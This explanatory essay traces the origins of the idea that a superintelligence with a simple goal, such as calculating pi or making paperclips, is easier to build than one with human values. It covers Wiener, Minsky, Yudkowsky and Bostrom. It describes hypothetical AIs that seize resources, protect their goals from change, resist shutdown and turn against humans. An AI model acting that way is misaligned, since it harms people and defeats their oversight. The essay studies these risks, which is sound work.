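# Origins of the claim that an AI with a simple goal is easier to build than one with human values

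## What does it mean to say that a simple goal is easier to build?

The ease claim is the idea, from the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI), that an AI with a simple final goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, is easier to build than one with human values. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, stated it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He suggested that an artificial mind might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating pi without end, or maximizing the number of paperclips. He wrote that "it would be easier to create an AI with simple goals like these" than one with human-like values.

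Bostrom was writing about superintelligence, meaning AI that reasons far better than any human. People would matter to a superintelligence whose only goal was to calculate pi only as obstacles, helpers or raw material. If the easiest superintelligence to build is one indifferent to people, a team could cause a disaster without malice, by taking the easiest route and giving little thought to goals. If a simple goal is not easier to build, or is easier only in a sense that has little to do with what people build, carelessness would not lead to disaster in this way, though it might in others.

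### Goals and utility

A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues as a means. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher whose work Bostrom cites, illustrates the difference in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* with a trip to buy chocolate. A person who wants chocolate pockets the car keys, but takes them out again when the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's chocolate. The person valued the keys, the car and the drive only as a way to get chocolate.

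To make this precise, decision theorists use a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, so that an agent can rank outcomes and prefer higher numbers. Actions rarely lead to one certain outcome, so an action gets an expected utility: the utility of each outcome that might follow, times its probability given the action, summed over all the outcomes. In symbols:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

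In Yudkowsky's example, someone's sister has pneumonia, and the choice is whether to give her penicillin. The utility is 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. She has a 90% chance of living with penicillin and a 30% chance without it. Giving penicillin therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. An agent that maximizes expected utility gives the penicillin.

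Suppose the probabilities stay the same but the utility function now counts digits of pi. This function has no term for the sister, so the agent neither values her survival for its own sake nor wishes her harm. If her survival doesn't affect the count, the two actions score the same and the agent has no reason to prefer either. If the money for the penicillin could buy a little computer time, the agent keeps the money.

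Anyone writing a utility function for human values would have to decide how much better each outcome is than the next, as well as which is better, because the size of the differences can change which action is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella scores 5, and leaving it at home scores 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the three values are changed to 4, 2 and 8, their order stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now scores higher, 4.4 to 4. For a pi calculator, each additional digit adds one point, and there seems to be little else to decide.

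### The classical picture

The formula has separate parts, and the claim that an AI with a simple goal is easier to build developed alongside a view of advanced AI as a machine with the same parts. In this classical view, an AI is a general planner plus a separate, explicit utility function that its programmers write.

| Part | What it does | Penicillin case | Pi calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Gives the probability of each outcome for each action | 90% survival with the drug, 30% without | The same facts about the world |
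| Planner | Searches for the action with the highest expected utility | Picks penicillin | The same search |
| Slot for the utility function | Holds the rule that scores outcomes | 1 if she lives, 0 if she dies | Number of digits calculated |

The planner proposes an action, the world model returns the possible outcomes with their probabilities, and the goal function scores each outcome. The planner multiplies each score by its probability, adds the results, and keeps the action with the highest total found so far. To turn an AI doctor into a pi calculator, a programmer would change only the goal function.

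Instrumental goals are not written into the utility function. Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* traces them to the agent's beliefs about cause and effect. If an agent stops believing that penicillin cures pneumonia, it loses its reason to give penicillin, but its utility function stays the same. A pi calculator's interest in electricity would likewise come from its world model. So "simple" in "simple goal" describes only the utility function, and the resulting behavior could be as complex as the world requires.

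Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, imagines a programmer who has to specify happiness as an AI's goal. No programming language has "happiness" as a built-in term. Defining it through other human concepts, such as enjoyment, doesn't solve the problem, because the definition must eventually be written in mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. Much of the intuitive appeal of the claim that a simple goal is easier to build comes from comparing this programmer with one who only has to specify the goal of counting digits.

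Yudkowsky did not offer his sketch as a blueprint. If each "action" stands for a whole plan, the number of actions to score grows exponentially with the plan's length, and he remarks that otherwise people would just go and build an AI this way. Other critics doubt the division into parts. A commenter in *Superintelligence 9*, a session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, objected that Bostrom takes for granted a single utility function over states of the whole universe. A program could accept a description of some limited domain and return good actions within it, and have no preferences about the universe at all. (The commenter still thought such a program dangerous, since anyone could ask it to optimize the universe.)

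*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues the point from biology. Classical decision theory assumes that what an agent knows and what it values are independent variables, but in living organisms the two evolved together, in the service of survival and growth. This evidence about organisms does not prove that an engineer could never separate knowledge from values. However, anyone who claims that a simple goal is easier to build has to argue that the two can be separated, because a machine without a separate place for its goal has nowhere to put the short line of code that specifies it.

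### Why the first goal would matter so much

The argument usually concerns a seed AI, an early AI that humans build and that then improves itself to much higher intelligence. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, describes researchers making a seed AI that becomes more and more helpful in improving itself, until it is the main source of its own progress. Its original goal would probably survive this process. Bostrom argues that an agent has an instrumental reason to protect its final goals from change, because it will get less of what it wants now if its future self wants something else. Muehlhauser and Helm therefore discuss a proposal to program the AI's goal system to want what people want before the AI improves beyond human control. The programmers might get no second attempt, so the outcome could depend heavily on which goal is easier to build.

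Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. For example, an AI built to calculate pi can always use another computer. Even a goal that sounds modest offers little protection, because an agent built to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to recheck its count, as long as nothing else it valued competed for the effort.

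Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent could, in principle, have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, excluding wisdom and moral insight. In the classical picture, improving the planner puts almost no limit on what can go in the goal slot.

### Three readings of "easier"

People who discuss whether a simple goal is easier to build tend to conflate three claims: that a simple goal is easier to write down, that an AI that pursues it is easier to build, and that such an AI is more likely to be built first.

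A simple goal may be easier to write, but this concerns only the part of the program that specifies the goal. A short program can count stored digits, while nobody knows how to write one that measures human flourishing. But some goals that sound simple are also hard to write. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that even "maximize paperclips" would be very hard to program explicitly. The programmer would have to decide whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometers long that could never hold paper, and paperclips that will never meet any paper because the machine has turned it all into more paperclips. Petersen concludes that explicit utility functions are out of reach for all but the very simplest goals. This suggests that Bostrom's three examples are not equally good, since a goal about digits of pi is easier to specify than one about paperclips.

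An AI is easier to build only if the whole system takes less work. Suppose that two AIs could share a world model and a planner, and that programmers install the goal by writing it. Then any work saved on the goal is saved on the whole system. This conclusion depends on both assumptions. If the goal is instilled some other way, such as by training, the length of its written definition may not determine how much work it takes. And if the planner takes decades and the goal takes a month, the saving is real but negligible. Designs also differ in the goals they accept. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can care only about direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal. Reworking that design to make it want to create huge diamonds in the outside world would not be easy, although "create huge diamonds" is a very short goal.

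Predicting which AI will come first requires considering what its builders want as well as what is easy to build. A car without brakes is easier to build than a car with them, but manufacturers fit brakes anyway. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly suggests that software engineers' overwhelming desire not to wipe out the world could outweigh even a very great difficulty in making AI safe. Engineers might also build bounded services instead of general optimizers. But a hurried team might install whatever goal gets its machine working soonest. The warning about carelessness depends on the prediction that an AI with a simple goal will come first. The ease of writing such a goal and of building such an AI are reasons to believe this prediction, but the car example shows that they are not sufficient.

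### Possible is not the same as easy

The orthogonality thesis implies none of the three readings of the ease claim, though it often appears next to that claim and can seem to support it. The thesis is that, for a given goal and a given level of intelligence, at least one possible agent has both. This applies equally to an AI that loves humanity and an AI that calculates pi, so it does not show which is easier to build or which will be built first. Bostrom writes in a footnote that orthogonality makes most combinations of goal and intelligence logically possible, but that it does not follow that giving a superintelligent agent some arbitrary or human-respecting goal would be practically easy, even for people who already knew how to build the intelligence. He calls this task the value-loading problem. His caveat also applies to calculating pi, which is an arbitrary goal.

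Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the orthogonality thesis from a strong one. The weak form says that for any tractable goal, meaning one that an intelligent being could work out how to achieve, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unusually complicated, because pursuing the goal takes no more thinking than the problem of achieving it requires. This is a claim about how hard a goal is to pursue, not how hard it is to install in an AI. It also doesn't imply that goals are easier to pursue when they are short to state. One of Yudkowsky's examples is the goal of making a certain cryptographic hash of the quantum state of the universe come out as zero as often as possible, which fits in a sentence but which nobody could work out how to pursue. Strong orthogonality therefore gives no reason to think a simple goal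 is easier to build without the further premise that human values are harder to specify or serve than a goal like calculating digits of pi.

An argument against orthogonality also threatens the claim that a simple goal is easier to build, because a superintelligent pi calculator cannot be easy to build unless it is possible. The philosopher John Danaher, whom *Superintelligence 9* quotes at length, describes one such argument, on which some true beliefs, especially moral ones, may necessarily motivate whoever holds them. If greater intelligence brings more true beliefs, a superintelligence would come to hold these and could not go on caring only about pi. Bostrom replies that a strong enough standing desire could override such beliefs, that high intelligence in his narrow sense might not bring them, and that a machine might have nothing that corresponds to human belief and desire. Danaher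 expects a committed moral realist (someone who thinks there are moral facts to discover) to reject the first reply, and finds the second harder to defeat. Given what is at stake, he advises proceeding as if orthogonality were true.

It is hard to say how often readers confuse possibility with likelihood. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* reports two small polls on what the thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 respondents chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility, though an early comment probably influenced them. The polls are too small, and too sensitive to wording, to support a firm conclusion. The same post observes that Bostrom's "easier" remark asserts a fairly strong relationship where readers expect independence. This is correct, but the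 relationship is between an AI's goal and the work needed to build it. The remark could be true even if the more intelligent machines that people eventually make showed no tendency toward any particular goal.

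## Where did the examples of the Riemann hypothesis, paperclips and pi come from?

People had been telling stories about machines with badly chosen goals for more than sixty years when Bostrom wrote about pi and sand grains in 2012. The stock examples appeared one at a time, and each writer used them to make a particular point, which was rarely about how hard the goal would be to build.

### Wiener's bottle factory

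Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture given in December 1959 and printed in *Science* the next spring, Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He pointed to checkers programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. Such a program reviewed past games, worked out which weighting of factors such as lost pieces and mobility correlated best with winning, and then played by the new weighting. Its designer could lose track of why it made a given move.

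Wiener worried most that a machine acting faster than people can follow might do its damage before anyone knew to stop it. He recalled the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carry water and nearly drowns. He also described the owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum productivity. A vast stock of unsalable bottles bankrupts him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If people cannot interfere once such a machine is running, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

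He also imagined a machine that learns to run a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to teach it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules while sacrificing the country.

Wiener's bottle factory looks like a direct precursor of the paperclip story. It has a dull product, a quantity to maximize and an owner who wanted profit instead. Wiener blamed the failure on incomplete communication between two "agencies" foreign to each other. He didn't compare how hard it is to install different purposes, though a reader could argue from his example that some are easier, because bottles are easier to count than the things an owner cares about. In his checkers and war machines, people supply the rules for victory and the machine learns the rest, so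 he didn't assume that people write everything in a machine's judgment by hand.

Other early writers worried about goals that sounded good. A timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), on the forum LessWrong, includes Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), in which robots must "serve and obey and guard men from harm". They interfere with every part of life and lobotomize people who resist. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that the important thing would be to give very intelligent machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he described a complex society of machines that carries on after humans are extinct but is pointless because nobody is there to take an interest in it. Williamson's robots do harm even though their short goal is about people, whereas the goals in the later examples don't mention people.

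### Minsky and the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. In the example, an AI trying to prove the hypothesis takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers. Writers usually credit the example to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research.

The evidence that the Riemann hypothesis example came from Minsky is second-hand. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) attributes it to him, but cites the 2010 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* rather than anything Minsky wrote. The timeline by lukeprog, which runs to 1993, has no entry for the example, though it cites Minsky's 1984 afterword to Vernor Vinge's story *True Names* among works about machines whose instructions have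 unintended results.

The earliest version with a firm date is in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a book-length proposal for designing AI with goals that benefit humans. He called the story the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", a name that was in his online glossary by that spring. In *Re: Singurapture*, a post to the Extropians mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technology, Marlow (2001) joked that the only way to get rid of some problems is to get rid of us. Yudkowsky replied that Marlow had just reinvented the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe.

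Yudkowsky introduced the scenario as an example of a failure that people often asked him about, and the passage doesn't mention Minsky. Yudkowsky was probably naming an idea that was already in circulation. Minsky may well have been its source, perhaps in a talk or a conversation, but other people could easily have thought of it too.

Yudkowsky used the story to separate two mistakes. In one, the AI has good final goals and works on the hypothesis because somebody asked it to. It then converts the solar system into computing hardware, killing that person. Yudkowsky regarded this as bad planning, like putting on shoes before socks. He had already written in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (March 2000) that even the simple planning programs of the day could avoid steps that interfere with the goal they serve. In the 2001 book he proposed, as a rough safeguard, that the AI check how many grams of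 matter an action would affect and think much harder about the consequences when the number is large. He also expected that an AI clever enough to dismantle the solar system would notice that doing so was unfriendly, and that many harmless mistakes of the same kind would turn up in the laboratory first.

The other mistake is to make the proof the AI's only final goal. Yudkowsky wrote that this "would require sheer gibbering stupidity". People who want a proof also want someone to be there to read it, and they don't want it badly enough to kill six billion people. A programmer who gives the AI only the goal of finding a proof leaves out these other values.

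Yudkowsky thought a team would have to be extraordinarily reckless to build an AI whose only goal was a proof. But he thought subtler forms of the mistake were common, especially among people who hoped to control an AI by making one of their own instrumental goals its final goal. He attributed the temptation to this wish for control, and did not say that an AI with a simple goal is the easiest kind to build.

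Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The episode doesn't test the story, because Claude is a trained model that Alpöge set to work on the problem, not an agent built with the proof as its final goal.

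### Who first wrote about paperclips?

Both Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote about an AI that makes paperclips in 2003, within five months of each other.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 March 2003 | On the Extropians list, Yudkowsky mentions a "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips" |
| 28 July to 2 August 2003 | A conference takes place in Baden-Baden, Germany, at which Bostrom presents a paper that uses the example |
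| 29 July to 5 August 2003 | The paper appears on Bostrom's website at some point in this week |
| 18 September 2003 | Bostrom is the guest in an online chat for members of SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky founded |
| June 2004 | Paperclips come up on SL4, whose members already treat the idea as familiar |
| February 2018 | Yudkowsky tells the podcaster Sam Harris that, as far as he knows, he was first |
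| February 2023 | Yudkowsky offers $200 to anyone who can find a still earlier message that he remembers writing |

Yudkowsky comes first on the public record. But a conference paper has to be finished well before the conference, so Bostrom probably wrote his in the first half of 2003 or even in late 2002, and the March message may not be older than his draft. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) cites two of Yudkowsky's works, *Creating Friendly AI* and a web page about an experiment on confining an AI, so Bostrom was certainly reading Yudkowsky, but it credits nobody for the paperclips.

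Yudkowsky's message doesn't seem to introduce a new idea either. He used the phrase in passing, with no explanation. In the same thread he offered AIXI-tl, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, as an example of something "superhumanly effectual, unalterably hostile, and nonsentient". He may have explained paperclips to the list before, or he may have picked a dull object on the spot. Searches of the public archives of both lists have found no earlier mention of paperclips, but those archives are incomplete. The Extropians list began in 1991, and its early members agreed to keep their posts private. lukeprog said the public record starts in 1998, but a reader then found posts from 1996 and 1997 in the archive.

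Later accounts don't settle who came up with the paperclip maximizer. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call it Bostrom's concept. An editor of the wiki entry *paperclip maximizer* removed a line that traced the idea to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky around 2003, and replaced it with a statement that Yudkowsky first mentioned it on the Extropians list. Yudkowsky wrote the earliest known text, but if those conversations took place, that may not show who thought of the example. It's still unclear which of them did, or whether they did so independently.

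### A bad choice of goal, or no choice at all

Bostrom's 2003 paper has two passages about paperclips. The first comes in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from other technologies. Bostrom warned against assuming that an artificial mind will have human motives, and wrote that it "seems perfectly possible" to have a superintelligence whose only goal is something arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Just before this, he said there was nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose goal is to serve humanity, and he did not say which of the two would be easier to build.

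In the second passage, a well-meaning team of programmers building a superintelligence makes "a big mistake in designing its goal system", and it turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom did not explain the mistake, and nobody in the passage asks for paperclips. Retellings tend to add an explanation. In *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), for instance, the AI's task is to improve the output of a paperclip factory.

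Even so, in Bostrom's version the people who designed the goal are at fault. In the same paper, he recommends building a superintelligence with an explicit goal structure and a clearly identified top goal, because such a machine could be relied on to keep a friendly goal if it started with one. This is close to the classical picture of a planner with a separate utility function. But Bostrom also thought that people might not always need to define the goal in detail, because they could ask the superintelligence to estimate what they would have wanted after thinking about the question for a very long time. If that worked, the programmers could write down much less than the whole of human values, and a simple goal such as paperclips would lose some of its advantage.

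Yudkowsky has since said that he meant something else by the paperclip story. According to a historical note in the wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, his intended lesson was about inner alignment failure, in which people give an AI one goal and its internal processes settle on another. Many readers took the story to be about outer alignment failure, in which people give an AI the wrong goal, in this case making paperclips. In a December 2018 tweet, Yudkowsky described a superintelligence whose utility function looks "randomly-rolled" to humans, and which happens to get the most utility per gram from tiny molecular structures shaped like paperclips. In this version, nobody wants actual paperclips. The word "squiggle" in the entry's new title is meant to stop people from picturing a paperclip factory.

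His account deserves some weight because he knows best what he intended, but he gave it fifteen years after the message. The known line from 2003 contains no mention of molecules and no explanation of how the AI got its goal. The lost message he offered the reward for would be better evidence, because he remembers it as being about losing control of an AI's utility function.

Yudkowsky's formal definition in *Paperclip maximizer* fits both readings. He gives the agent a utility function that adds up the number of seconds each paperclip exists over the lifetime of the universe. The agent would behave the same way whether a programmer typed in this function or some process inside the machine arrived at it.

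But how easy a goal is to build depends heavily on where the goal comes from. If nobody chooses it, a short definition saves no work, and ease depends on which goals the process tends to produce. Such a goal might not be simple. An AI that fills space with little bent wires could be following a rule that takes many pages to state, with the wires being only the most efficient way to score well on it.

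### Sand grains and the digits of pi

Bostrom's 2012 paper lists three possible AI goals in a single sentence: counting the sand grains of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi and making paperclips. The surrounding argument is again about human motives. Bostrom borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers that show a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist assumed that a giant insect would share human tastes. Bostrom reasons that a real alien would at least be a product of evolution, and so would probably care about food, injury or offspring. An AI need not care about any of these, and the three goals illustrate how far from human its concerns might be.

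He gives no source for the pi or sand examples. His paper is the earliest datable text for both, although a mailing list or the notes for a talk could contain an older use.

Like the Riemann hypothesis, pi is pure mathematics, and people have no apparent reason to object to a machine working on it. Yudkowsky had remarked in 2001 that once an AI achieves a goal that no later event can undo, its own survival is of no further use to it. An AI that wants only a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might therefore stop when it has one, unless it wants to keep checking the proof. A pi calculator never finishes, because the digits never run out. In the paper's conclusion, Bostrom gives pi the role that the Riemann hypothesis plays in the story credited to Minsky. The pi calculator gathers resources without limit and cooperates with people for as long as it expects cooperation to yield more digits. If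 it comes to expect more digits from a world without humans, it turns against them.

The remark that such goals would be easier to build also appears in 2012. It is absent from Wiener's essay, Yudkowsky's discussion of the Riemann hypothesis and Bostrom's first paperclip paper. Yudkowsky's line about an intelligence that makes endless paperclips doesn't compare that machine to a friendlier one either. These texts present such a machine as possible, dangerous or foolish to build. According to the wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, paperclips were chosen because they lack emotional charge and because people are "very unlikely" to build such an AI. Bostrom's sentence uses the same goal as an example of one that is easy to give to a machine. A goal can be easy to build and still unlikely to be built, but the older texts don't support the comparison with human values.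 That comparison depends on a view of how much work it would take to give a machine human values, and for that problem Bostrom referred readers to two papers from 2011, one by Daniel Dewey and the other by Yudkowsky.

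## How did Yudkowsky come to see friendly goals as extra work?

Yudkowsky at first thought that giving an AI human-friendly goals would take no work. As a teenager in the mid-1990s, he expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to find the right goals by itself. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, one of a series of autobiographical posts from September 2008, he recalls hearing the objection that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person. He dismissed this as denial because he had reasoned out his own code of ethics, and he concluded that superintelligence would bring "supermorality".

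By 1997 he had an argument for building a superintelligence as soon as possible, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Suppose that life has no meaning. Then every outcome has a utility of zero, and this possibility adds nothing to the expected utility of any action. If p is the probability that life does have a meaning, then:

EU(action) = p × EU(action, if life has meaning) + (1 − p) × 0

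The young Yudkowsky argued that if life has no meaning, no action is better than any other, so people may as well act as if it has one. Philosophers have failed to agree on what that meaning is for 2,500 years, so he thought people should build a superintelligence to find out. To anyone who objected that the machine might wipe out humanity, he replied that either wiping out humanity was the right thing to do, or nothing was right and there was no reason not to build the machine.

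The argument assumes that a mind that discovers the right thing to do must then do it. Yudkowsky says he never noticed making this assumption. He had thought of "should" as an essence that motivates any mind that grasps it. In *Could Anything Be Right?* he recalls believing that even a completely empty mind would see a moral imperative to think about morality. He later answered that thinking means running some particular computation, and an empty mind has nothing with which to choose one.

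If the early view were true, friendly goals would take no extra work, and a superintelligent pi calculator would be harder to build than a friendly AI. Yudkowsky based his strategy on this view. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he wanted to build any superintelligence as fast as possible, using any method that looked like it might work.

His doubts began in 2000 with what he took for a small flaw. He realized that some people might prefer that an AI not kill them even if life is meaningless, which would give them a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected this wish. He says in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that he thought of Brian Atkins, who had funded the start of his Singularity Institute and would probably prefer not to die. So he began to ask how a programmer could specify a fallback morality and put it into a machine, in case it found none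 of its own. This was the first time he treated an AI's goals as something to engineer, though he still saw the work as a contingency plan.

This account comes from memory, and Yudkowsky warns that he can't bear to reread his old writing and isn't sure of the order of events. But he had given up the early view by December 2004, when he wrote in a mailing-list message that he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences.

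### Learning friendliness from programmers

The contingency plan grew into a book of nearly 300 pages, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which used the name "Friendly AI" for advanced AI that acts to benefit humans and not to harm them. Yudkowsky called final goals supergoals and instrumental goals subgoals, and described how desirability passes from supergoals to subgoals. In his example, doing A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing A has 8.94, so the AI does A. An event with an 83% chance of leading to A gets 83% of the difference, which is 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If A's consequences become less valuable and its desirability drops to 19, the event's desirability drops to 0.83 × 10.06, or 8.35.

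In the design Yudkowsky proposed, friendliness is the supergoal. The AI improves itself only because it predicts that doing so will lead to more friendliness later, and self-improvement stops being a goal if that prediction changes. The design looks like the classical picture, but Yudkowsky told readers not to take the boxes in his diagram literally. A box marked "Goal B" might stand for a tangle of memories and abstracted experiences.

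Yudkowsky divided the job of making an AI friendly into three problems. Content is getting the AI to make a given decision correctly, acquisition is building an AI that can learn what friendliness is, and structure is building one that wants to learn it. He thought that only structure was unique to Friendly AI. Acquisition was probably harder than structure, but he expected that anyone who could build an AI intelligent enough to need friendliness would already have solved the general problem of how a machine learns, which a team building an AI to calculate pi would also have to solve.

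The programmers would supply the content a little at a time by answering the AI's questions about hypothetical cases and real decisions. The AI would generalize from their answers and ask for their reasons. Yudkowsky thought that with a good enough structure, even someone who answered on gut instinct, with no theory of ethics, might produce the same AI as an expert. He stressed the "might" because an AI with no initial idea of what to absorb could go wrong in several obvious ways.

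Programmers make mistakes, so the AI also had to be able to doubt what they had told it. A summary on the Alignment Forum, *creating friendly ai*, explains that the AI would treat its current supergoals as its best information so far about what friendliness is, not as "correct by definition". It would treat a programmer's statement as further evidence. A friendly AI could then correct an error in its final goal, which an AI with a fixed utility function would have no reason to do.

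Yudkowsky also kept the content of friendly goals fairly modest. He assumed what he called volition-based friendliness, in which the AI tries to prevent involuntary pain, death and alteration, and otherwise tries to do what people ask. He thought that letting each person decide, for example, whether life is better than death "enormously simplifies" many moral issues.

In the book's most optimistic passage, Yudkowsky answered a skeptic who imagines an AI destroying humanity to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He pointed out that the story is frightening only because everyone who hears it, including the skeptic, knows that this would be unfriendly. People make that judgment with complicated mental machinery. If an AI could fully understand this machinery, he wrote, "there may be no need for design compromises". Under his own division of the problem, this hope also depends on solving structure,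 because an AI could understand human judgment perfectly and not care about it.

### How much extra work did he expect in 2001?

Yudkowsky compared friendly with unfriendly AI in a short section near the end of the book. He wrote that Friendly AI "may require great depth of understanding", even relative to the understanding needed to create AI at all. But he predicted that even a project racing for superintelligence would spend fewer programmer-hours on friendliness than on the rest of the AI "by at least an order of magnitude". A rival that ignored friendliness would probably gain less from doing so than from having more money or better researchers.

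The work Yudkowsky had in mind included safeguards such as a counter that tracks the changes an AI makes to itself. After 50,000 changes that no programmer has reviewed, the AI should want to stop improving itself. At 51,000 it should want to save its state and shut down, and at 51,050 an emergency routine shuts it down regardless of what it wants. Yudkowsky called a basic version of this a relatively mundane programming problem. He added that any pauses would have to be short, or a less careful project would get ahead.

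Yudkowsky made an exception for a world with vastly more computing power than AI requires. A team could then use directed evolution, in which a computer generates many programs and repeatedly keeps and varies the most successful, so nobody has to understand the result. He thought friendliness would be somewhat harder to get by this method, and that teaching it could take up more of the programmers' time than anything else. A project that cheated by skipping this work would finish first. He wrote that humanity might survive with ten leading projects competing, but not with a hundred.

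Yudkowsky expected faster computers to reduce the intelligence people needed to build an AI, but saw no reason why they should reduce the intelligence needed to make it friendly. In 2001 he believed that building an AI still took more intelligence than making it friendly, so anyone clever enough to do the first could also do the second. He expected this to stop being true as computers improved, and thought somebody might eventually create an AI by accident.

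In the book, Yudkowsky argues that unfriendly AI will become easier to build than Friendly AI, and estimates that for now the difference is about a tenth of the work. In both cases he is comparing Friendly AI with whatever a team would build if it gave friendliness no thought, not with an AI built to pursue a simple goal.

### From a small job to the hard part

Yudkowsky dates his real change of mind to when he understood what he calls an optimization process, which is anything that squeezes the future into a narrow range of possible outcomes. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he says the idea came from a science fiction story he was trying to write, about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes. Until then he had contrasted human intelligence with natural selection. The story's physical effect gave him a third example, and he began to look for what all three had in common.

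Yudkowsky came to hold almost exactly the classical view. He wrote that an AI would steer the future anywhere if someone "put in the corresponding utility function". He also realized that his 1997 design, an AI that nobody had given a goal, would not have discovered morality. As far as the design made sense at all, it would have filled space with general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

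LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* dates this realization to 2003, the year of his first known mention of an AI that makes endless paperclips. Yudkowsky says that in 2001 he didn't know whether such a superintelligence was possible. He may be exaggerating his earlier doubts, since he wrote in the 2001 book that most forms of unfriendly AI would lead to human extinction.

His estimate of the work changed as well. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) again split Friendly AI into three tasks. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a well-specified goal fixed while an AI rewrites itself was relatively straightforward in theory, and that choosing something nice for the AI to do was harder. The remaining task, which he called "the hard part", was designing a framework for the goal that doesn't automatically wipe out humanity. For example, an AI that people reward by pressing a button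 when it pleases them might cover the solar system with ever-larger records of its total reward.

Yudkowsky asked readers to compare all this with "the easier problem of wiping out the human species", and listed ways to do it:

- Tack together pieces of AI design that happen to work, without understanding why, until the result improves itself.
- Use a method such as directed evolution, which keeps no fixed goal.
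- Learn how to keep a goal fixed through self-improvement, but not how to choose one that does what the programmer thinks it does.
- Wait for faster computers and use brute force.

Nobody on this list sets out to build an AI with a simple goal. In the first two cases and the last, the team doesn't really choose a goal. In the third, it chooses one but gets a different one.

Yudkowsky proposed that the AI work out what people want instead of reading it from a list. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would not help him, because he would have asked for box B had he known. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat humanity the same way and act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". It would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. The strength and clarity of those wishes would count as well as the number of people who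 held them, so a firm preference of 10% of people might outweigh a muddled one of 60%. The AI would need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. If the wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, an AI early in its development would call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

A programmer would not need to write human values down for such an AI. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who tried to write the extrapolation itself as an ordinary program would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless", and he meant instead to teach the task to an AI that was already generally intelligent. The AI would still have to follow the right procedure, whatever the programmers called it. A programmer could write "volition-extrapolating dynamic" above a routine that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. Indirect specification therefore reduces what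 programmers must say about values, but they must still make the AI's procedure refer to what they mean.

### Hibbard and the smiley faces

By 2006, Yudkowsky was circulating a draft of the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which appeared in 2008 in a book that Bostrom co-edited. In it he distinguished philosophical failure, in which people build what they meant to build but it turns out to be the wrong thing, from technical failure, in which the AI doesn't work the way its builders think it does. He used the many honest people who supported communism in the 19th century as an example of philosophical failure.

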